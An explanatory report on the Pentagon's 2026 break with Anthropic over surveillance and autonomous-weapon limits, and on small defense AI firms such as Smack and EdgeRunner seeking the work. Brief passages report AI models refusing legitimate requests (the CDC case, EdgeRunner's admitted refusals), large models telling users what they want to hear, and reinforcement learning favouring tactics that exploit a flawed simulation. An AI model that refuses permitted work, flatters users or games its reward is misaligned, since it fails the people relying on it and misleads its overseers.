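# Small AI companies and Pentagon contracts after the break with Anthropic

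## How the Pentagon came to depend on Anthropic and then dropped it (July 2025 to March 2026)

Until early 2026, Anthropic, a San Francisco company, was the main supplier of AI models for classified work at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Its product, Claude, is a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out tasks on its own. Between 27 February and 5 March 2026, the Trump administration cut Anthropic off because the company would not give up two limits on what the military could do with Claude. A month later, Reuters reported that small defense AI companies, including Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI, were suddenly in demand. Whether the break made room for such companies depends partly on what Anthropic had been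 supplying and partly on the slow process of selling software to the military.

### Four agreements with a ceiling

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The CDAO (2025) called them frontier AI companies, meaning companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The four were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model plans and carries out a chain of steps instead of answering one question at a time. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that the Pentagon did not say which missions it had in mind, though it had previously mentioned intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection.

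The $200 million attached to each award was a maximum, so it doesn't show how much revenue a company received. Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, a reprint of the official release, describes the awards as "each with a $200M ceiling", and Albon wrote "up to". It is less clear how much the Pentagon actually paid Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) searched the government's public spending database, USAspending, and found only one contract with the company, a State Department award of $18,960. The Pentagon may still have paid Anthropic, because public databases cover some kinds of agreement poorly, and money for Claude that passed through another contractor would probably be listed under that contractor's name.

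The money was also a small sum for Anthropic, though it would have been a very large one for a start-up. Spread over the agreement's two years, even the full amount would have been less than one percent of Anthropic's sales, which were running at $14 billion a year in February 2026.

### How Claude reached classified systems

By the time of that announcement, Anthropic was already in the Pentagon's systems through Palantir, a data-analytics company with long-standing military business. Anthropic had been a Palantir subcontractor since 2024, according to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). In November 2024, the two companies announced that Claude would work in an environment where Palantir already ran software and which the Pentagon had cleared for secret data. Anthropic therefore didn't have to build and secure a classified system of its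 own.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest chronology of what followed. The court issued it on 27 August 2026 in one of the lawsuits that Anthropic brought after the break. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for the more sensitive kinds of unclassified data.

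Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings, according to Ma (2026) in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. The official is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who runs the Pentagon's AI work. He explained Claude's lead in largely commercial terms, saying that Anthropic had sent engineers to work alongside its users and was by then "deeply embedded", while other AI companies had put less effort into winning large institutional customers. Anthropic said the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

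Anthropic delivered a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before putting it to use. The court found that Anthropic could not then see what users typed, change the model or switch it off. Its usage terms, which set out what the AI could be used for, were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

### Two limits and the Pentagon's answer

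Michael took over the AI portfolio in August 2025 and read the contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication, that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including a ban on using Claude to plan strikes with missiles or bombs. He set out to renegotiate with every model supplier. That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing also using Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. As a condition, the Pentagon required Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

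Anthropic gave up most of these restrictions. The two it kept had been in its terms for military customers throughout, and its chief executive set them out publicly on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) wrote that "using these systems for mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values" and that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

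Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons could expire, because it rested on the models not being reliable enough. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models' reliability. He made no such offer on surveillance. His objection there was to the law itself, which lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A capable model could automatically combine those records into a portrait of anyone, at enormous scale, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent this.

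The Pentagon answered that elected government and the law, not a vendor, decide how the military uses its tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing a person familiar with the talks, reported that Michael argued the government should have the final say, not individual companies. He told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon is not the FBI and has no interest in surveillance, but he acknowledged that it does want autonomy in weapons. He said he gave Anthropic's team scenarios such as a swarm of hundreds of drones descending on a base where people are asleep, or a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to react. By his account, Anthropic would concede an exception and then ask him to call whenever he needed another. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he said. Anthropic called the claim about phoning for permission "patently false". Michael replied that 20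 people in the room could confirm it.

It is doubtful that the weapons limit had much practical effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) observed that no one outside the department knows of any frontier model being used in an autonomous weapon. But the limit went beyond existing policy. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can meet that requirement by deciding to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. "Lawful" use therefore included something that Anthropic's terms forbade, even if the military was not yet doing it with Claude.

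### The January memorandum and the "whoa moment"

In early January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. Anthropic has described the exchange as routine and technical, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a hint that Anthropic might cut off access. Michael has said the Pentagon's alarm began then. He wondered what would happen if the software went down in the next operation, or if "some refusal happened", meaning that the model declined to answer a request because it treated the subject as unsafe or against policy. He took the question to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In the podcast interview that Ma reported, Michael called the result "a whoa moment for the whole leadership", because the Pentagon was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without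 another alternative".

The Pentagon did depend on Anthropic, but Michael's case that this was dangerous looks weaker. Anthropic could not switch Claude off, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that the company had no objection to the use of its tools in the raid. The refusals that the government's lawyers cited in court came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A supplier could still decline to renew its contract or to provide the next model. Any customer with only one supplier has that problem, whatever the supplier's views on weapons, and Michael's remedy was to have several. "I want all of them," he said of the big AI companies, on identical terms, "because I need redundancy." He went to OpenAI, xAI and Google.

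Hegseth had meanwhile extended the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic to every company selling it AI services. On 9 January 2026 he signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum that requires "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It directed the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. This requirement, the lawful-use standard, has no exception for small companies.

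Hegseth also praised "robust competition by small teams" and told program managers to insist on open interfaces, so that an outside company can connect its product without the main contractor's help. But he wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". Few companies other than the frontier developers can meet that criterion with a model of their own.

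### The break

The dispute became public in January and February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei published a long essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account of having no alternative. He then said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from covered defense contracts. Or he might invoke the Defense Production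 Act, which allows the government to compel a company to supply it. In a statement two days later, Amodei said that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. He refused the demand. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that the Pentagon's latest compromise offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Fortune (2026) reported that Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" on X.

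At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and went further, writing that no company that does business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

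Hegseth signed the formal determination afterwards, on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. The determination was narrower than the post. It cites a 2010 statute that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems where an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them, but gives no power over a contractor's unrelated business. Hegseth made a second designation the same day under a separate procurement law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) excerpts the order in which the appeals court in Washington named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for that second designation. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told all components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts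 with suppliers.

The military kept using Claude after that week in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify possible targets. Officials expected to finish moving classified work off Claude in about October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The courts later split over the two designations. The California court threw out the first in August, and the appeals court upheld the second in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

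### What the emails add

Michael set out the Pentagon's official reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, that it had asked for an approval role in operational decisions, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. His emails with Amodei, which became public on 30 June 2026, are instead about Anthropic's guardrails. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling them "just not workable" and offering "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei answered that American law permits some domestic surveillance and that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

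This is an argument over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had become public. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." That is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. The Next Web, citing reporting by The Guardian and ProPublica, also noted that Michael had held stock in xAI, one of the companies in line for the work. This does not show that the stock influenced him, and his complaint about the terms was consistent from the start.

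To replace Claude, another supplier had to accept the lawful-use standard and then get its own product onto the same networks. It did not have to show that Claude worked poorly, since nobody had faulted its performance.

### How a small company sells software to the Pentagon

Getting there takes several steps, and a company can complete one and stall at the next.

The Pentagon usually begins by paying for a prototype, which a military unit tries out. It often does this through an Other Transaction agreement (OTA), a flexible contract that is exempt from most procurement rules. Congress meant OTAs to attract companies that do not normally work for the military and cannot afford a department of contract lawyers, though large companies use them as well. OpenAI's $200 million award, which the Pentagon listed in June 2025, was a prototype OTA with an expected completion date of July 2026, DefenseScoop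 reported. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, it may award the larger follow-on production contract to the same company without a new competition.

The second step is security accreditation. Before software can run on a military network, a responsible official has to examine it and sign an authorization to operate, which accepts the remaining risk on the Pentagon's behalf. For cloud systems the test depends on the impact level (IL), the Pentagon's grade for how sensitive the data may be. The department's cloud security guide sets four of them:

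| Level | Data the system may hold |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-sensitivity information |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but not for release |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national-security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |

The versions of the guide published through 2024 do not include an IL7, so a claim to be "IL7 ready" does not match any level in them. Companies and officials generally use the label for systems that hold Top Secret data, which are approved under separate rules.

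Anthropic's facility clearance alone took 18 months, and the authorization it won in June 2025 was for IL4 and IL5, which do not cover classified data. It reached secret networks by running inside a system that already had approval. A small company can do the same by putting its model on a larger company's accredited platform, but it then depends on that company. It can also avoid the cloud through edge deployment, running the model on a local device or server with no connection to a distant data center. The impact levels are rules for clouds, so they do not apply in the same way to a laptop in a vehicle, though someone still has to authorize the laptop.

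Many promising products then fail because no budget line exists to buy them, a gap that people in the trade call the valley of death. A command or an innovation office typically funds a prototype with research money that it can use for a year or two. To buy the product in quantity, an armed service needs an office that wants it and has money for it in the budget that Congress passes. The services start to assemble that budget roughly two years before the money arrives. A start-up can therefore finish a successful trial, with soldiers who like the product, and find that nobody has money to buy more.

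The last step is a production contract, which pays for fielding the software across a unit or a whole service and supporting it for years. The large sums are usually in these contracts. A company that announces a Pentagon contract may mean a production contract or a small trial worth far less.

In his January memorandum, Hegseth tried to speed up the second step. He ordered officials to recognize one another's authorizations more quickly, so that a company would not have to repeat the process for each customer. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board cannot waive the third step, because only Congress can appropriate the money.

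## What the small companies were building before demand rose (2025 to March 2026)

When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, Smack Technologies, with 19 employees, was building software that plans military campaigns. EdgeRunner AI, which had 21 employees in 2025, was adapting other companies' language models to run on a laptop without an internet connection. Both had started well before the dispute and had reached the stage of prototypes and research agreements, but neither had a general-purpose model that could replace Claude. How much they could gain from the break depended partly on how much of Claude's work their products could do.

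### Smack Technologies

Andrew Markoff and Clint Alanis, who had served together in Marine Corps special operations, founded Smack in 2024. Markoff traces the company to 2016, when he ran targeting for the Kurdish and Iraqi forces fighting to retake Mosul from the Islamic State. He recalled matching weapons to targets on whiteboards, drawing the schedules in PowerPoint and crashing the file-sharing system every morning when his team tried to upload them, in an interview with Cerebral Valley titled *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*. Munitions were also short, and Terrill (2026) reports in *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* that Markoff constantly calculated in his head whether a target justified a weapon that he might soon need for a better one.

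Smack designed its main product, Omega, to do that calculation. Omega plans what the military calls fires, meaning strikes by artillery, missiles and aircraft. In a demonstration that Smack usually reserves for generals, a commander uploads intelligence and planning documents, then selects the units taking part and the boundaries between them. Omega generates possible plans and lists the advantages and drawbacks of each, and the staff adjust the plans. A plan can cover a month or two of strikes, sequenced to wear down the enemy's forces gradually.

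Smack split the problem by how far ahead a commander is looking, and tried each part with a different service. It worked on the coming months with the Marine Corps, the next one to four days with the Air Force, and immediate decisions with the Navy, then began joining the three into one product. Federal Times' *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026), a copy of the Reuters story from April, reports that Smack won the Marine Corps contract in March 2025 and delivered a successful prototype that October. The software cut a planning process that normally takes months to about 15 minutes. The faster plans could still be worse than those a staff spent several months on, and Smack doesn't appear to have published a comparison.

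The other product, Alpha, is a display worn on the forearm that would show Omega's output to troops in the field. The Next Web's *Smack Technologies raises $61m* describes it as a replacement for the whiteboards and grease pencils that units still use to track a fight. Alpha was at a much earlier stage of development than Omega. About six months after the break with Anthropic, Smack was still hoping to field ten to twenty prototypes.

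On Monday, 2 March 2026, three days after President Trump's order against Anthropic, Smack Technologies announced that it had raised $32 million in total from its first outside investment and a larger round led by the venture firms Geodesic Capital and Costanoa Ventures. Investors had probably committed most of the money before the break with Anthropic, since they almost never negotiate a round over a weekend.

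In the same announcement, Smack called itself "the first frontier AI lab for national security". That is a loose use of "frontier", since Smack's models are small and do one kind of job.

### How Omega makes a plan

Markoff gave his fullest technical account to DefenseScoop in October 2026 (*Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*), so some details may be newer than the break with Anthropic. He said Omega uses many small models, which draw on methods ranging from classical planning algorithms to deep reinforcement learning.

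A classical planning algorithm starts with a list of possible actions. For each action, the programmer specifies what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. The algorithm then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. The same inputs always give the same plan, and an officer can trace why each step is there. The search is difficult because there are so many possibilities. Twenty tasks can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, even before anyone chooses which aircraft or missile does each one.

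Reinforcement learning avoids searching through every possible plan. The software tries many plans in a simulation, receives a score for each, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring choices more likely. After enough practice, it can quickly propose promising plans. Smack keeps the details of its system private, but a common way to combine the two methods is to let the learned model suggest options and the classical algorithm check that they are possible.

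The simulation is the hard part, because nobody has data from the war that Smack is preparing for. "There is no training set for World War Three, right?" Markoff told reporters, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*. So Smack makes its own training data. Its staff interview people with recent military experience, combine what they learn with the physics of aircraft, weapons and sensors, and generate a scenario. Experts go through it frame by frame, marking what would never happen and why, and the staff try again. Once they have a good scenario, they produce thousands of variations. Cerebral Valley quotes Markoff comparing the process to making movies about the war for the software to learn from.

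Smack needs the experts because simulating the physics exactly would take too much computing. Markoff thinks a perfect model of every aircraft and sensor would eventually yield the tactics pilots already use, but not within anyone's lifetime. His team therefore argues about which tactics to build in from the start and which to leave open in case the experts are wrong.

### One strike, worked through

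As an example of Omega's use, Markoff gives the January raid on Venezuela, multiplied by a hundred. In such an operation, sensors have to find the targets, strike aircraft and escorts arrive from all over the world, and one task must happen a set number of seconds before another.

A much smaller case shows the difficulty. Suppose a commander wants to bomb a missile launcher at noon. An air-defense radar protects the launcher, and the bombers will come within its range at 11:50, so something has to destroy the radar by then. The commander has a ship 600 kilometers away with cruise missiles that fly 15 kilometers a minute. A missile needs 40 minutes to reach the radar, so the ship must fire by 11:10. The launcher can also drive away, so a drone has to watch it until the bombs land.

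The ship fires on time, but at 11:20 the drone's camera fails. The missile is already in the air and will hit the radar at 11:50 whatever the commander decides. Each possible fix would disrupt another part of the plan. Another drone could reach the launcher by 11:55, but that would delay the strike on the second target it is watching. The bombers could instead wait half an hour, if a tanker can refuel them and the enemy doesn't switch on another radar in the meantime.

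A competent officer could work this out by hand, but Markoff described planning for a theater of 100 million square miles, about half the surface of the Earth, in which each munition must hit its target within ten seconds of the planned time. Against an enemy with strong air defenses, he expects American forces to break in briefly, strike, leave, and repeat. Planning each of these attacks now takes three to four days. He wants it done in minutes or seconds, with the plan updated as aircraft turn back and new targets appear.

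He argued to Defense One that models like Claude "have no way to optimize between those goals" and cannot do detailed calculations of time and space. A language model writes a plan by predicting text one fragment at a time. Nothing in that process forces a missile's flight time to equal distance divided by speed, or prevents the same drone from appearing in two places at once, even if the schedule looks good. Omega can represent both constraints as rules that a plan must satisfy.

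This is a good argument against relying on a language model alone, but it is weaker against one with tools. Claude can write and run code, and a user could have it pass the arithmetic to an ordinary scheduling program, much as Omega relies on classical algorithms. The relevant test would compare Omega with Claude connected to good planning software, but there seems to be no public test of this kind. *AI Joe* (Knight, 2026) reports Smack's claim that its models "will soon surpass" Claude at planning and carrying out military operations, which implies that they had not yet done so in March 2026. That same month, unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Anthropic's AI was "vastly better for warfare" than anything else on the market, though the rivals named were ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

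### EdgeRunner AI

EdgeRunner's product is closer to what most people mean by AI. It is an assistant that answers questions, summarizes and translates documents, transcribes speech and writes code. But it runs entirely on the user's own machine, which can be air-gapped (cut off from every outside network). Tyler Saltsman, a former Army logistics officer, founded the company with Colton Malkerson. Both had worked at Amazon's cloud business and at Stability AI, an image-generation company, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

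By May 2025 EdgeRunner had raised $17.5 million. It had ties to the military, but most were unpaid or preliminary. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Raises $17.5M to Develop Air-Gapped, On-Device AI for the Warfighter* lists a cooperative research agreement with the Air Force Research Laboratory. Under this type of agreement, a government laboratory can share staff and equipment with a company but cannot pay it. The Pentagon had also marked EdgeRunner as "awardable" in an online marketplace, which makes a product easier to buy without committing anyone to buy it. Later the company let Pentagon staff use a trial version for free.

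EdgeRunner's best-documented work is a model called EdgeRunner 20B. The company's own staff explain how they made it in the paper *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025). They started with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model that is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. The "20b" refers to its roughly 20 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

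They then trained it further on 1.6 million pairs of questions and answers that other language models had written from military documents and websites. Software split each document into pieces, and one model summarized the whole document. A second model used the summary as background to write questions and answers about each piece. A third checked the pairs and approved, repaired or discarded them.

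The training, known as fine-tuning, adjusted the parameters of gpt-oss-20b to make right answers more likely. The adjustments had to be very small. In one pair of trial runs, making them ten times larger raised the errors on infantry questions from about 35 percent above the finished model's to more than 500 percent above. The team wanted to add knowledge rather than improve reasoning. When it also trained the model on worked-out reasoning from a larger OpenAI model, the answers got worse.

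The result is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. gpt-oss-20b produced 23 tokens, or word fragments, per second on a MacBook Air, which is slow but usable. It produced 262 per second on a powerful graphics card, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet.

### The test against GPT-5

The paper's title claims "military task parity with GPT-5", which was then OpenAI's leading model. FitzGerald and colleagues tested both models on four sets of questions, each at low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before it answers. EdgeRunner 20B won three of the twelve comparisons and lost two. The other seven were ties because the differences were too small to rule out chance.

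| Test set | Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Loss | Win | Win |

All seven ties came from the three small tests. The large test produced a clear result every time, as would be expected if the small tests were too short to separate the two models. If a model gets 10 percent of 142 questions wrong, the standard error of that figure, a measure of how far it might be off by luck, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 142), or about 2.5 percentage points. The model's true error rate could easily be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. On 5,000 questions, the standard error is only 0.4 points.

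Some of the ties therefore hide differences that would matter to a soldier. On the medic questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B made about 32 percent more errors than GPT-5. The researchers called this a tie because equally good models would produce a gap that large about 8 percent of the time, and they had set the cutoff at 5 percent. On the cyber questions at the same setting, it made 39 percent more errors, but the standard errors were 56 points for EdgeRunner's model and 41 for GPT-5, so we can conclude very little from that figure. To show that two models are equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would be harmless and then show that the real one is almost certainly smaller, which the paper doesn't do.

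The wins on the large test are more solid, though modest. EdgeRunner 20B made about 5 percent fewer errors than GPT-5 at both the medium and high settings, but roughly 69 percent more on the medic questions at the high setting. The paper gives only relative figures, not the actual scores, so a reader cannot tell whether 69 percent more errors means a handful of extra mistakes or dozens.

The test design probably favored EdgeRunner's model a little. The company produced three of the four test sets with a version of the same process that had generated its training data, although it removed overlapping questions and had three Army officers vet the rest. A human expert wrote the fourth, on cyber, from scratch, and EdgeRunner 20B did not win on it at any setting. Another AI model graded all the answers. GPT-5 also had to answer from memory, whereas in practice either model could be given the relevant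 manual. EdgeRunner keeps the questions secret for national security reasons but offers to let military personnel and civil servants audit them.

The study supports the claim that a small model trained on the right material can answer questions about military doctrine about as well as a much larger one did in 2025. That is useful, but narrower than the headline of the company's press release, *EdgeRunner Achieves GPT-5 Level Performance For Key Military Tasks*. Answering a question about how artillery units find enemy guns is a different task from analyzing a pile of intelligence reports or carrying out a long chain of steps. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5 with more capable models since then, so the result is little evidence of how EdgeRunner 20B would compare with the best models now. EdgeRunner can repeat the process with a newer open-weight model, as long as someone releases one.

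### Second Front, webAI and IntelliGenesis

The other companies in the news coverage did different kinds of work. Second Front sells Game Warden, a platform that already meets the Pentagon's security requirements, and doesn't make AI models itself. Other companies can run their software on the platform and rely on many of the controls already in place. Second Front's *2F Game Warden* advertises this as a faster and cheaper route to an authorization to operate. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which promotes Second Front as a partner, gives the example of OpsLab, a software company that had estimated that reaching IL5 by itself would take up to two years and cost $1 million.

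EdgeRunner became a Second Front partner in 2025. For a company with about 20 employees, Second Front's service could remove much of one obstacle to selling to the military, though it doesn't create a budget for buying the product. Second Front can profit whichever AI company the Pentagon chooses, so it benefits from a rush to new suppliers but doesn't compete with Anthropic.

webAI sells a platform for running private, customized models on a customer's own devices. It is small beside Anthropic but hardly a struggling start-up. webAI has announced a valuation of $2.5 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that its customers included Oura, the maker of a health-tracking ring, and that other businesses used its models to monitor store traffic and manage airport gates. Its public-sector business is led by Jason Rathje, a former Air Force acquisitions officer.

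webAI is also one of the companies in Project Aria, an Army program that pairs technology companies with military problems. The Army announced the program on 5 March 2026, less than a week after President Trump's order against Anthropic, and it would be easy to take the program as a response. It wasn't. Song (2026), in *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA*, had described the program in January, and the U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) traces it to an exercise in September 2025.

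Project Aria began with three teams. One was automating the Army's budget process, and another was predicting which spare parts a depot in Alabama would need. webAI joined the third, which was building a "model armory". webAI (2026) explains that a soldier would describe a task in ordinary language and receive a model packaged for that task and ready to run on their own device. The Army was therefore looking for small, local models before it lost access to Claude. In October 2026, it awarded webAI $14.5 million under the program.

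IntelliGenesis, a defense AI and cybersecurity company, entered the discussion mainly as a critic. Its chief innovation officer, Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander with a doctorate in cognitive science, told Defense One that large models often give users the answers they want to hear. His company was developing a method to make a model challenge its user's assumptions by asking what would follow if a premise were false. In principle, the method could work with any language model, including Anthropic's.

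The remaining three companies had products that overlapped with Claude. Smack competed for some of the operational planning that the military did with Claude. EdgeRunner and webAI could handle everyday document work and answer questions, particularly offline. None of them offered a replacement for all of Claude's military uses. In April 2026, Smack and EdgeRunner were still trying to get their systems approved for more highly classified data.

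### The case for running models locally

Supporters of edge deployment point out that Claude, ChatGPT and similar models run in large data centers, so a soldier whose radio link is jammed cannot use them. The data centers are also targets, and Defense One cites Iran's targeting of an Amazon facility in Bahrain. Markoff expects future wars to be more decentralized than any before, and he told Mike Stone of Reuters that troops will have to make most tactical decisions before their data can reach a central system. Omega's models are small enough to run on local servers, which can continue planning within limits set by headquarters when communications fail.

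Control and cost are also arguments for local models. Rathje says that military organizations want "sovereignty", meaning control of the model, the data and the equipment. A cloud supplier can change or retire a model, but a customer who has an open-weight model on a laptop can keep using it. FitzGerald and colleagues estimated yearly cloud costs of $249 for a user who asks ordinary questions, $6,273 for one who gives a model longer, multi-step tasks, and $14,454 for one whose model checks for new information every minute. A local model has no per-use charge, but this comparison leaves out the price of the computers, and the Pentagon would have to buy, secure and update a great many of them.

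The large companies had also left some of this market open to smaller ones. When OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, its national-security lead, Katrina Mulligan, said the contract limited the models to the cloud so that nobody could build them directly into weapons or sensors. That restriction didn't cover gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already released for anyone to download and EdgeRunner had turned into a military product for laptops.

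Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran who runs the investment firm AIN Ventures, told Defense One that a model that is "85% as capable" and works on a poor battlefield network "beats GPT-5 in a data center you can't reach." He accepts that no start-up will beat the largest models on tests of reasoning. His 85 percent figure is illustrative, and he has invested in a number of defense start-ups, so he stands to gain if the Pentagon agrees with him.

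His logic is sound for users who have lost their connection, but those who still have one can use a better model. Much military AI use is of the connected kind. Williams himself said that the command responsible for the Pacific had been using AI extensively at its headquarters for more than a year, and intelligence analysts generally work in buildings with good networks. So edge models look more like an addition to what Anthropic supplied than a substitute for it.

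They are also harder to deliver. GovCIO Media & Research's *New Army Acting CIO Pushes AI From Enterprise to Tactical Edge* reports Army official Chiulli's view that AI for the whole organization is easier to introduce because software suppliers can deploy and support the major models themselves.

### Borrowed models and borrowed faults

Williams described the new companies as making open models usable in classified settings rather than trying to "out-train OpenAI". This saves them a great deal of money, but they also inherit the models' flaws. One common flaw is that a model gives false answers in the same assured tone as true ones. Defense One points out that hiring veterans to develop the software doesn't fix this.

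EdgeRunner's own results are consistent with this. Besides the military questions, the company tested its model on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. EdgeRunner 20B's results did not differ significantly from gpt-oss-20b's at any setting. Like the ties with GPT-5, this cannot prove that nothing changed, but it gives no sign that training on 1.6 million military records made the model more truthful. The company also acknowledged that its models might refuse legitimate military requests as harmful, a problem it later studied separately. Even WarClaw, its later software for carrying out tasks, is an adaptation of OpenClaw, a popular framework built by others.

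Smack is less exposed, because it gives outside language models only a narrow role and grounds their responses in its own data. Its weak point is the simulation, because reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well in the simulated war, including tactics that succeed only because the simulation is wrong. There is no real war between major powers to check it against, and an officer may not notice the mistake, since Omega is meant to do calculations too complicated for a whiteboard. Smack therefore relies heavily on experts to correct the scenarios, and their knowledge goes out of date. Markoff, who left the Marines in 2017, says his already has and that Smack must keep hiring people with more recent experience.

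## The reported rush to small suppliers in March and April 2026

On 9 April 2026, almost six weeks after President Trump's order against Anthropic, Reuters published a story by Mike Stone that Defense News and Federal Times also carried. It reported that defense AI start-ups were "suddenly fielding calls from generals, combatant commanders and deep-pocketed investors". It said stalled contracts were moving, and investors who had shown no interest were now contacting them.

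Nearly all of this came from three chief executives: Andrew Markoff of Smack, Tyler Saltsman of EdgeRunner and Tyler Sweatt of Second Front. Each gains if customers and investors believe that demand is rising. The story quotes nobody from the Marine Corps, the Navy or the Space Force, the services reportedly in a hurry.

The story cites two unnamed people from the Pentagon. One, an official, said the department would keep deploying "frontier AI capabilities" through "strong industry partnerships", but this gives no information about small companies. The other, a technologist, had earlier told Reuters that the falling-out with Anthropic, and the discovery of how heavily the department relied on one supplier, forced it to look for more. The technologist's remark is the only support in the story from inside the government, and it concerns the general policy of having more suppliers, not any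 particular contract.

### Smack and the Marine Corps

Smack gave the most detailed account. It won its Marine Corps contract in March 2025 and delivered a successful prototype in October. The project then stalled, and Smack still had no clear direction in early 2026. The Marine Corps had budgeted full production for fiscal year 2027. Such gaps between a successful trial and a budget to buy the product are common.

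Within weeks of the break, the Marine Corps invited Smack to several meetings about how fast the software could go into production that year. Markoff described "very specific guidance and movement and energy" toward having the prototype ready for combat operations in 2026. He said the military was telling him, "We want more, we want demos". U.S. Special Operations Command, which oversees the special forces of all the services, also showed interest almost immediately.

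Reuters also repeated the claim that the prototype compresses months of planning into roughly 15 minutes. The story gives no source for the figure, which presumably came from the company, and it is unclear what the 15 minutes cover. Much of a months-long planning process is gathering intelligence, briefing commanders and getting their approval, and software that writes plans quickly would not remove those steps. In August, Stone reported a narrower claim from Smack, that Omega generates options in minutes and repairs a disrupted plan in seconds, which is more plausible and would still be useful.

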